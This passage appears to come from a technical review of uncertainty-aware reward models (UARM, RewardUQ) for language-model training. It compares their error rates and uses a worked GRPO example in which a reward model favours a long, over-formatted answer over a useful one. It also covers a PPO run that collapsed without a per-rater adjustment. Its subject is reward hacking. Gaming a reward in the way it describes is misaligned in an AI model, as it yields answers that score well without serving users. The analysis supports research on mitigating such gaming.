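UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but only narrowly on the first two. Some of its advantage over the random half comes from choosing responses whose ratings vary less. On UltraFeedback, its error was 74% lower than the random half's, but the published figures imply that its ratings also had only about 55% as much variance. As a share of each half's variance, the error was 44% for the random half and 21% for UARM's. The methods also make different predictions, so a lower error may reflect more accurate scores rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

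For training, UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance N and multiplies the response's influence by S/(S + N), where S is the variance of the group's scores after subtracting the average noise. In Pan and colleagues' example, a user asks for a brief tip. In a group of four responses with an average score of 9, a short, useful response scores 8 and a long, over-formatted one scores 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful response a training weight of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so it discourages the better answer.

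If N is 100 for the long response and 1 for the other three, UARM cuts the long response's weight to about +0.40, but the useful response's weight becomes −0.22. The useful response still counts as below average because the group average includes the unreliable score of 20. Giving doubtful scores less weight in the average might fix this.

According to its abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves trained models, but the paper reports no training results. *RewardUQ* did not test training either. The null result for active learning is a reason not to assume that better uncertainty estimates will help in practice.

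Raj reports a small PPO experiment with the per-rater adjustment. Training with the unadjusted reward collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model reached 1, while training with the adjusted reward did not. The adjustment corrects differences in how raters use the scale, so the experiment does not test whether a reward model can detect its own errors.
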